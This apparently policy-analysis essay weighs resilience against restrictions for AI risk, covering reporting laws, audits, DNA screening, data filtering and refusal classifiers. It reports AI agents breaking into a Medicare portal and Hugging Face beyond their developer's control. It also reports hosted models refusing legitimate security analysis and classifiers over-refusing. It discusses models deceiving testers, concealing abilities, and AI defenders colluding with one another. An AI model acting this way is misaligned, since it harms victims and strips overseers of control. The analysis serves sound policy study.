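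Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so both laws have the same gaps as California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

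The EU AI Act covers more models than California's law because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay, and can face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The version published in July 2025 allows two days for a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so it can be reportable before it injures anyone, unlike in California.

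These reports could also help governments outside Europe. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. By contrast, some US state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their own internal AI use.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

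| Date in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email about 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
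| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have learned of the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologizes at a parliamentary hearing |

The information took about 92 days to reach the head of government because of three delays, each of which needs a different remedy: up to 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and nine inside the Australian government.

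A legal deadline would have shortened only the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email to the agency. With a 72-hour deadline, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier, and with a 15-day deadline, by 27 August, 14 days earlier. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned to "inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

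Faster discovery would have saved more time. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have found the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorized contact with the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is encouraging, although the evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

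The nine-day delay inside government would be the cheapest to shorten. A published contact point, staffed around the clock and required to alert national officials, would keep warnings from sitting in an inbox meant for public tips.

Existing US state laws would probably not have required a report of the breach, because it caused no known injury and nothing made public shows that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that increased catastrophic risk. Even a report to California might not have reached the Australian government. SB 53 lets officials forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments or the victims.

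OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about similar incidents. It said in the fall that it was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for more. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is about what two days of that search costs, so the penalty alone gives a large company little reason to look. Public embarrassment and the threat of stricter laws probably matter more. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this.

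### Auditors and embedded evaluators

SB 53 mostly relies on developers to assess themselves. Large developers write their own safety frameworks, choose the tests and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The law then penalizes them for breaking their own rules, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken its commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. Outsiders have trouble proving or disproving such a claim without access to the company's records.

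Independent auditors could check these records. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits of leading AI companies, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would also have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

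In September 2026, several companies voluntarily promised outside scrutiny. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but come from outside organizations. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can stop cooperating without breaking the law.

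Embedded evaluators can see problems that a yearly audit would miss, such as a warning that managers ignore. But they may come to depend on the company's goodwill, and they can reveal only what their agreement allows. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted them to 18 days of activity, although the company had detected irregular behavior weeks earlier, in May. The investigators also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, so their report, though valuable, could not show the public whether the company had acted responsibly.

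For the new pledges to produce useful evidence, evaluators would need to choose what they examine, publish their findings without the company's approval (apart from details that would help attackers) and keep their access after an unfavorable report. A law could guarantee these conditions. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation that include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. The recommendations are not yet law.

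### What reports and monitoring can miss

Developers cannot monitor an open-weight model after someone downloads it, and reporting laws may not cover such models in the first place. According to the Epoch AI estimates mentioned earlier, even the leading Chinese open-weight models had not crossed California's threshold by October 2026.

Evidence about these models has to come from the organizations that encounter attacks. Hospitals can report intrusions, banks can report fraud, and DNA suppliers can report suspicious orders. Victims often won't know whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model. But their reports would still show which attacks are becoming more common, and that is often enough to decide what defenses to improve.

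Monitoring hosted models threatens the privacy of innocent users. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day, 100 of which are serious attempts at misuse. A classifier that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 99 real cases and about 100,000 innocent ones. If employees checked every flagged conversation, they would read roughly 1,000 innocent ones for each real case, including some about illnesses, legal trouble or confidential work. A company can reduce the intrusion by monitoring only for the most dangerous uses, limiting who may read flagged conversations and publishing totals instead of transcripts. But people with a legitimate need for secrecy may still move to open-weight models, where no developer can observe them.

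Incident reports are also slow to reveal how likely rare disasters are. If an AI catastrophe had a 26% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of avoiding one for ten years, so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk was low. Near misses provide evidence sooner because they are more common. Governments learned something about badly controlled agents from the intrusions that OpenAI disclosed to over 100 organizations, before such an agent caused a disaster. This is a strong reason for reporting laws to cover incidents that hurt nobody. However, if a terrorist group used an open-weight model to plan a biological attack, there might be no reportable incident before the outbreak.

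## Which risks are visible and recoverable enough for resilience to work?

Monitoring, reporting and repair help only when people get a chance to respond. Critics of resilience can therefore raise an objection that holds however quickly or slowly AI spreads:

1. To learn from a harm, people have to notice it, trace it to its cause, contain it before it spreads too far, and survive it.
2. Some AI risks may fail at least one of these conditions.
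3. For those risks, resilience alone is not a strategy.

Noticing and tracing a harm depend on legibility, which is how well people can detect and understand a risk in time to act. Containing and surviving the harm depend on recoverability, which is how well people can repair the damage, carry on and learn from it.

The conclusion is limited, because resilience still has value where it is not enough. Spare hospital beds, for example, would save lives even in a pandemic that nobody could have stopped. The argument also does not show that limiting access would work any better.

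### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts it with anticipation. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes his definition of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers. He defines resilience as the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to learn from them. For example, banning a drug until its maker proves it safe is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases provides resilience.

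Wildavsky argued that nobody can tell in advance which imagined dangers will turn out to be real. Preparing for the wrong ones uses up money and attention that could have helped with the dangers that do arrive. He therefore saw general wealth as a form of protection, and pointed out that the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed far fewer people than a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year.

According to Short's *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky favored anticipation only when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. When either condition was missing, he preferred more resilience, because precautions might do more harm than good.

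Screening DNA orders meets both conditions fairly well, since experts know which sequences are dangerous and suppliers know how to refuse an order. Experts disagree about whether loss of control over AI will happen, and nobody has a proven remedy, so it meets neither condition. By these conditions, Wildavsky would have left loss of control to resilience, even though it is the risk that most worries critics of resilience.

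That result is odd because his conditions cover what people know but not how bad a mistake would be. He gave severity more weight elsewhere. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky wrote in *Trial Without Error* (1979) that society should guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest as they came. He added that leaving everything to resilience would overload society's ability to respond. He also accepted in the 1988 book that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

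Wildavsky's own reasoning explains why severity matters. He held that a system stays stable because its parts take risks, fail and adapt. When a company goes bankrupt, for example, its competitors learn from its mistake. This works only while failures stay within the parts, because an error that destroyed the whole system would leave nobody to learn from it.

Short also objects that Wildavsky counts total benefits and harms but gives little attention to who bears them, and that people hurt by someone else's experiment may not accept that society as a whole gained. Short adds that many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, partly through public health monitoring. Governments had to plan and pay for that monitoring, so the learning that Wildavsky valued depended partly on anticipation.

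### Bostrom and Ord on errors without a second chance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials.

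If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be about 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Defenses that stopped 99.9% of them would still let about eight succeed.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technical progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its shared problems, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

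The remedies he considers include extremely effective policing, possibly with surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. These could be disastrous themselves. A government able to watch everyone could use that power to prevent its own removal, so a precaution against one irreversible harm might cause another. Toner notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology. She advises those who want only a short delay not to imply that they support such surveillance.

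The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Precipice* (2020) why trial and error fails for existential risks. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization or a permanent dystopia. Humanity usually improves its safety after something goes wrong, but it would have to avoid every existential catastrophe without ever having experienced one.

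Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident each year, and people halve the risk after every accident. If they can recover each time, they will on average have had two accidents after 30 years and cut the annual risk to 2.5%. But if they can't recover from the first accident, the annual risk stays at 10% until it happens, and the chance of avoiding it for 30 years is about 4%.

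Past survival is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because only people whose civilization survived can look back. This weakens a point made by Makrehchi, who finds no true singularity in history and notes that societies absorbed even nuclear weapons into new institutions.

Ord's argument shows how to treat a risk of this kind if it exists, but not that AI poses one. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10 over the next century. Narayanan and Kapoor reject personal judgments of this sort as a basis for policy.

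### Four kinds of risk

Sorting risks by legibility and recoverability separates the cases in which trial and error works from those in which it may not.

| | Society can recover | Recovery is difficult or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to notice and trace** | A sudden crash caused by automated trading | A pandemic started with AI's help |
| **Hard to notice or trace** | A hospital prediction tool that misses most cases | Gradual democratic decline |

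On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use this Flash Crash as an example of successful regulation after a failure. Automated high-frequency trading may have contributed to the crash, and regulators responded with new safeguards such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. Resilience works well in a case like this because everyone could see the crash at once and the market was open again the next day.

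Epic, a company that sells medical record software, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, partly because it used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is known only after a doctor suspects the condition. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A doctor who sees one missed case may blame bad luck, so the pattern becomes clear only when someone compares the tool's predictions with many patients' outcomes. The hospital can then switch the tool off, which makes the failure recoverable for society but does not help patients who have already died.

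If an attacker started a pandemic, doctors would probably notice the new disease within weeks, as they did with COVID-19, and investigators might eventually trace it to the attacker. Vaccines and masks could limit the deaths but not undo them, and society might not recover from a disease far deadlier than COVID-19. Managing this risk therefore has to depend much more on prevention.

**Democratic decline.** A government that uses AI to monitor journalists and target critics may weaken democracy through many small steps, each of which its supporters can defend. By the time most people agree something is wrong, the courts, newspapers and elections that could have corrected it may no longer be independent.

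Resilience measures can make a risk more visible or easier to recover from. Regular independent testing would make the sepsis tool's failures easier to see. An attack that destroys a hospital's only copy of its records would be very hard to recover from, but offline backups could limit the disruption to about a week. Because such measures can make more risks suitable for trial and error, there is a strong reason to invest in them early.

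However, people do not always act on risks they can see. The AI Futures Project lists antibiotic resistance, climate change, public debt and unaffordable housing as problems that earlier generations could have tackled. In each case, people could benefit now and leave others to bear most of the harm later.

### Slow harms

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, slow harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding matter far more than an AI catastrophe. They add that such harms can escape correction because their causes can be hard to establish. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually identify the cause, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The effects of social media are much harder to attribute, and research on them remains inconclusive.

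Measurement error can hide a slow decline. Suppose a country's press freedom, scored out of 100, falls by one point a year, while measurement error moves each year's score by up to five points in either direction. Two scores taken five years apart might show no decline. After 20 years the country would have lost 20 points, and researchers would still have to work out how much of the loss was due to AI.

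Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if governments and companies took no extra measures, and then if they took practical, cost-effective ones. The experts gave their estimates in three rounds in late 2025 and could see each other's reasoning between rounds.

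| Risk | No extra measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe AI | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |

Power centralization fell by the fewest percentage points of these five. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organizations developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it. Saeri and colleagues also cite an argument that governments and companies have had to share power because they need people's work, purchases and consent. If AI replaced much of that work, strikes and boycotts would have less effect.

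These figures are more reliable as evidence of what the experts fear than of how likely it is. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, although a rich country could recover from such a loss. The experts may also have imagined different measures, and the 95% interval for power centralization without extra measures runs from 12% to 25%.

General resilience may help with slow harms even when learning from them does not. A country can fund independent newspapers and protect its courts without first proving that AI is damaging them. But this works best while those institutions are still strong, so it has to begin before the harm is obvious.

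### The dispute over speculative and distant risks

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute step 2 of the objection for the case Ord worries about most, an AI system that escapes control. They consider this risk speculative, whereas they regard nuclear war as a real risk of uncertain size.

The AI Futures Project replies that this distinction is incoherent because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the lower and upper quartiles of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 were 16% and 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters also differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is harder to forecast, but considers this a difference of degree.

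It also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard unevenly, because they treat the erosion of social trust as a real danger although nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect trust. They can answer that earlier technologies caused similar disruption, such as the harsh working conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution. Those precedents give their concern some historical basis, but not a reliable probability.

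The AI Futures Project's reply is stronger where it accepts the distinction and argues that dismissing speculative risks means treating deep uncertainty as safety. It compares this to the mistake of the "base-raters" whom the economist Tyler Cowen described in early March 2020. They expected that the worst outcomes of COVID-19 would not happen because the world seldom changes that quickly, while "growthers" extrapolated from the rapid spread of cases.

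One fear that came true is weak evidence, as the AI Futures Project recognizes when it mentions the unfounded Halley's Comet scare of 1910. It also acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly tell governments to ignore speculative risks. They advise governments to take measures that help in any future and to resist restrictions based on disputed forecasts. Both sides support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so their disagreement is over more burdensome precautions.

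Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project also disagree about distant risks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a world of advanced but controllable AI, and decline to describe what might follow it. They compare this to the early Industrial Revolution, when planning for an industrial world would have been useful but trying to predict electricity would have been futile. From this comparison, the AI Futures Project guesses that they expect a delay of 50 to 100 years. It argues that even then the danger would fall on people's children, and some basic preparation would be worthwhile.

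Wildavsky's condition that people must know what to do limits how much they can prepare. Doctors understood how bacteria become resistant decades ago and could have prescribed fewer antibiotics, but no one in 1780 could have written safety rules for power lines. Today's AI researchers are somewhere in between. They can study deception in existing models, but they do not know whether their methods will work on much more capable ones.

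### Can downstream defenses stop an AI system?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main practical proposal is to defend against misaligned AI primarily by protecting the systems it might attack. A well-protected power grid resists intrusion whether the intruder is a criminal or a malfunctioning AI agent.

They also expect organizations to catch dangerous AI systems early by testing each system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

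The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are so careful. In 2025 the chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and its developer soon put it back online. The incident shows that a company can release a badly tested system to millions of people. But users noticed the failure immediately and the developer could reverse the update, so the incident belongs in the same cell of the table as the trading crash.

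A system that behaves well only while people are testing it would be much harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and combine several layers of protection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the usefulness of examining a model's internal workings depends on its design and on how much developers invest in the methods.

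Layers of defense help only if they fail independently. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of dangerous actions will get past all three. If they share a flaw from similar training, they may all miss the same 10%. The AI Futures Project fears an extreme version of this, in which the defenders' AI systems are misaligned too. In one of its scenarios, the United States and China each rely on AI for protection against the other, and the two AI systems make a deal with each other.

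It compares the problem to espionage. An intelligence agency needs good computer security, but it must also make sure its own staff are not working for the enemy. Similarly, downstream defenses are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but they cannot replace making the systems trustworthy. The AI Futures Project adds that society may get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

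Saeri and colleagues also conclude that measures by deployers and users would come too late, or be too small, to prevent the most severe harms. They infer this mainly from experts' judgments about who is responsible, and they did not test any defenses. Hospital backups can clearly reduce the damage from an attack, but the conclusion is more plausible when the attacker is an AI system that can disable the backups and the people who maintain them.

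Toner prefers adaptation to nonproliferation for managing misuse, but her argument doesn't cover loss of control. Someone can therefore accept her whole case against using nonproliferation to prevent terrorism and still support limits on frontier development. Toner suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation talk about terrorism because fear of an AI takeover sounds less respectable, and she thinks their case would be more credible if they stated their real concern.

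### What the Hugging Face intrusion showed

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is unusually direct evidence because the intruders were AI agents acting outside their developer's control. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. The damage was contained, and Hugging Face kept operating.

For supporters of resilience, the case met all four conditions. Hugging Face noticed the attack and contained it, OpenAI found the cause, and both companies survived to learn from it. Ordinary security work, including an automated alarm and log analysis, worked against agents that no human attacker was directing. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the same defenses can protect against both misuse and misalignment.

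The companies also learned from the failure, and OpenAI now monitors its agents in real time during training. By Wildavsky's reasoning, this limited failure made a larger one less likely.

Critics can point out that Hugging Face's response depended heavily on favorable circumstances. Hugging Face is a technology company with a skilled security team and the hardware to run its own AI model for the investigation, whereas a small clinic has neither. In Australia, no one noticed the June breach of the Medicare portal until OpenAI reported it. Both intrusions involved agents from the same developer, but the one at Hugging Face was far more visible.

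Tracing the attack also depended on OpenAI's ability to examine its own agents' records. If the agents had been running on someone else's copy of an open-weight model, there might have been no developer with records to check. The agents would also have been harder to trace if they could have altered those records.

Four days passed between the disclosure and the discovery of the attack's source. Hugging Face could repair its systems without knowing who had attacked them, but only OpenAI could stop its agents at the source. The four-day delay did little harm in this case. If the intruder had been a self-copying program that doubled the number of infected machines every 12 hours, that number would have grown 256-fold in four days.

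OpenAI had detected irregular behavior in May, but the June and July intrusions still happened. People learn from small failures only if someone recognizes what they mean and has the authority to act on them.

The case is therefore good evidence that people can detect, trace and contain today's rogue agents, at least when the victim is competent and the developer cooperates. It is much weaker evidence that they could do the same with agents that are better at hiding than investigators are at finding them. Supporters of resilience can expect defenses to improve along with the agents, but we can't tell from one contained intrusion which will improve faster.

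### When to change course

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should stay ready to change course if AI develops unexpectedly. For this to work, officials need a warning while they can still act. They also need to agree beforehand on what would count as a warning, since people who have defended a policy for years can usually find a reason to wait for more evidence.

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI still behaves like earlier technologies:

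- **Forecastability.** Can simple models still predict how AI performance improves?
- **Self-improvement.** Do AI systems substantially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight?
- **Governance.** Do audits, adversarial testing and incident reports still reduce harm, or is harm growing faster than oversight?
- **Resources.** Do computing power, energy and data still limit progress?
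- **Absorption.** Can labor markets, schools and laws adapt within years, or do changes overwhelm them within months?

These tests are more useful than a general promise to stay flexible, but they lack thresholds, which a government could add. For the governance test, it might record how long developers take to notice when their agents break into outside systems. If the typical delay rose for two quarters in a row while intrusions also increased, the government would review which systems companies could keep running.

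The tests also depend on evaluators being able to see what AI systems can do and are doing. A system that concealed its abilities could make the self-improvement test look reassuring, and an agent that avoided detection would never appear in the figures on delays. Evaluators would need to plant known faults and stage intrusions to find out what share the monitors miss. If monitors caught 95 of 100 staged intrusions this year and only 70 the next, officials would know that their other figures had become less reliable, even if reported incidents had fallen.

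## Which narrow restrictions fit a resilience-first strategy?

Some harms are so hard to notice or repair that even strong supporters of resilience accept a few restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor count even removing dangerous knowledge from a model as nonproliferation. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they still allow "limited exceptions" but do not list them. Toner supports targeted limits to gain time, but not lasting ones.

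A targeted restriction limits one narrow hazardous capability, material or group of users and leaves general access open. Narayanan, Kapoor and Toner's objections to broader limits suggest five tests for an acceptable one:

- **Narrow hazard.** The rule describes the danger precisely enough for people to know whether it applies to them.
- **Little lost benefit.** Few lawful users lose anything they need, so few could reasonably reject the rule.
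- **Workable chokepoint.** Attackers have to go through a limited number of suppliers, and will still have to when AI is cheaper.
- **End or review date.** The rule lapses, or officials have to justify it again, once attackers have other ways to get the same thing.
- **Defense under way.** Somebody is using the time to reduce the harm that would follow if the restriction failed.

### Screening DNA orders and customers

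DNA screening comes closest to an exception that Narayanan and Kapoor would accept, because it restricts a material and they already favor limits on dangerous materials and equipment. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes that suppliers like his own company check orders against databases of pathogens and toxins. When a sequence matches, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

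Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace nucleic acid screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies began screening voluntarily. This gave an advantage to competitors that didn't screen, because screening costs money and delays some orders.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders a condition of federal life sciences funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives this funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report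 flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. Violators can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), biosecurity experts who commented to the journal *Science* welcomed the policy but pointed out several gaps. The table combines these with NTI's analysis.

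| What the policy leaves out | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals | A law covering every supplier |
| Orders shorter than 50 nucleotides, which a buyer could spread among suppliers | Sharing of information between suppliers |
| Benchtop DNA synthesizers already in use | Trade-in or buy-back schemes, which the policy encourages but does not require |
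| Suppliers outside the United States | Similar rules abroad, or conditions on selling to US customers |
| Ways of altering DNA that do not start with a synthetic order | Other laboratory controls |

Closing the first gap would strengthen the chokepoint most. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets 2030 goals of having more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers, and 90% recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened, and nine in ten of those recognized a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would face a 72% chance of detection. An attacker who knew which suppliers don't screen could avoid detection by ordering from one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

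Two bills before Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers. On 12 November NTI urged Congress to merge S. 3741 with the House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. California's AB 1864 would set similar requirements within the state. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

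Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026) called for it, and The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories. The letter describes screening as one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures. AI companies have an interest in a rule that puts the work on DNA suppliers, but major US suppliers have also endorsed legislation that covers the whole market.

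Screening does well on the tests for a narrow hazard and little lost benefit, because most researchers never order a dangerous sequence. It does less well on the review date, because the policy allows up to four years between reviews, and Gammack warns that AI can already redesign a dangerous sequence to keep its function without resembling anything in the databases. NTI wants a review every two years and tests of screening software against AI-designed sequences. NIST may also not get the funding it needs for its new duties.

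Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They used automated filters to remove text related to biological threats, then trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

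O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of material that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models given existing safeguards after ordinary training. They performed just as well on unrelated tasks.

Removing knowledge after training is less reliable. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, "unlearning" methods tend to hide hazardous knowledge instead of deleting it. Researchers have reversed the effects of leading methods by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

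Filtering has limits too. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. Their models were also small, and a much larger model, such as Kimi K3 with about 300 times as many parameters, might work out some of the missing knowledge from the remaining training data. Researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities, so developers have to guess what to remove.

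Biology models are a harder test. In 2025, the Arc Institute released Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as humans, other animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on those viruses.

Later that year James Black and colleagues retrained Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. This made the model better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It could also identify some mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape the immune system, but it scored only 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Retraining therefore partly reversed the exclusion, but the recovered ability was weak, and predicting the effects of mutations is much easier than designing a working virus.

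Filtering works best for hazards that developers can separate from useful knowledge. Most people who use a language model to write reports or software would not notice if it knew little about dangerous viruses. Scientists who study those viruses would lose some help, but they could give the model the relevant papers or use an unfiltered model under supervision. By contrast, removing everything useful for hacking would probably make a model worse at programming and at fixing software flaws.

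Filtering training data is a less secure chokepoint, because it protects the public only if every developer of a comparable model does it. As training gets cheaper, more developers will be able to train such a model on unfiltered data. A developer that finds it has removed too much data can later publish a model trained on a fuller dataset.

Filtering counts as nonproliferation by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. But it is one of the few safeguards that keep working after a model is published, so it could also allow developers to release models they would otherwise have to keep private.

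### Refusal classifiers and vetted access

Refusal classifiers, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, block forbidden requests and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested this approach on 10,000 synthetic attempts to trick a Claude model into giving forbidden answers. The classifiers cut the share of successful attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The model also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and took 23.7% more computing power to run.

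The classifiers could wrongly block 0.38% of requests on average but a much larger share of those from a small group. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 10,000 come from professionals working on dangerous pathogens. The classifiers would block 3,800 harmless requests. If three quarters of these came from the professionals, the classifiers would block about 29% of the professionals' requests and about 0.1% of everyone else's. In cybersecurity the affected group is much larger, and its members may need help urgently, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to analyze the attack on its systems.

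Vetted access is meant to reduce this drawback. Users prove who they are, where they work and why they need the model, and the developer relaxes the classifier for them. As with the similar checks that DNA suppliers make on their customers, a dishonest employee of a respected institution may pass. Vetting also works only if approved users get useful access. In OpenAI's own test, the lower tier of its Daybreak program barely increased the share of advanced cyber requests that the model completed.

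A fair vetting program would need quick decisions, written reasons for refusals and an appeals process. It would also need a way for competent people to qualify without the backing of a well-known institution. Otherwise, the restriction would take too much benefit away from the defenders with the fewest alternatives.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a safety measure can become a reason to give AI systems more access to private data. For example, a chatbot might judge a user's intentions better if it could read that person's web searches. They see this as part of a wider pattern of developers giving AI systems more autonomy and resources in the name of safety. Vetting avoids some of this access by checking credentials once instead of watching everything a person does, though developers may still want to monitor approved users.

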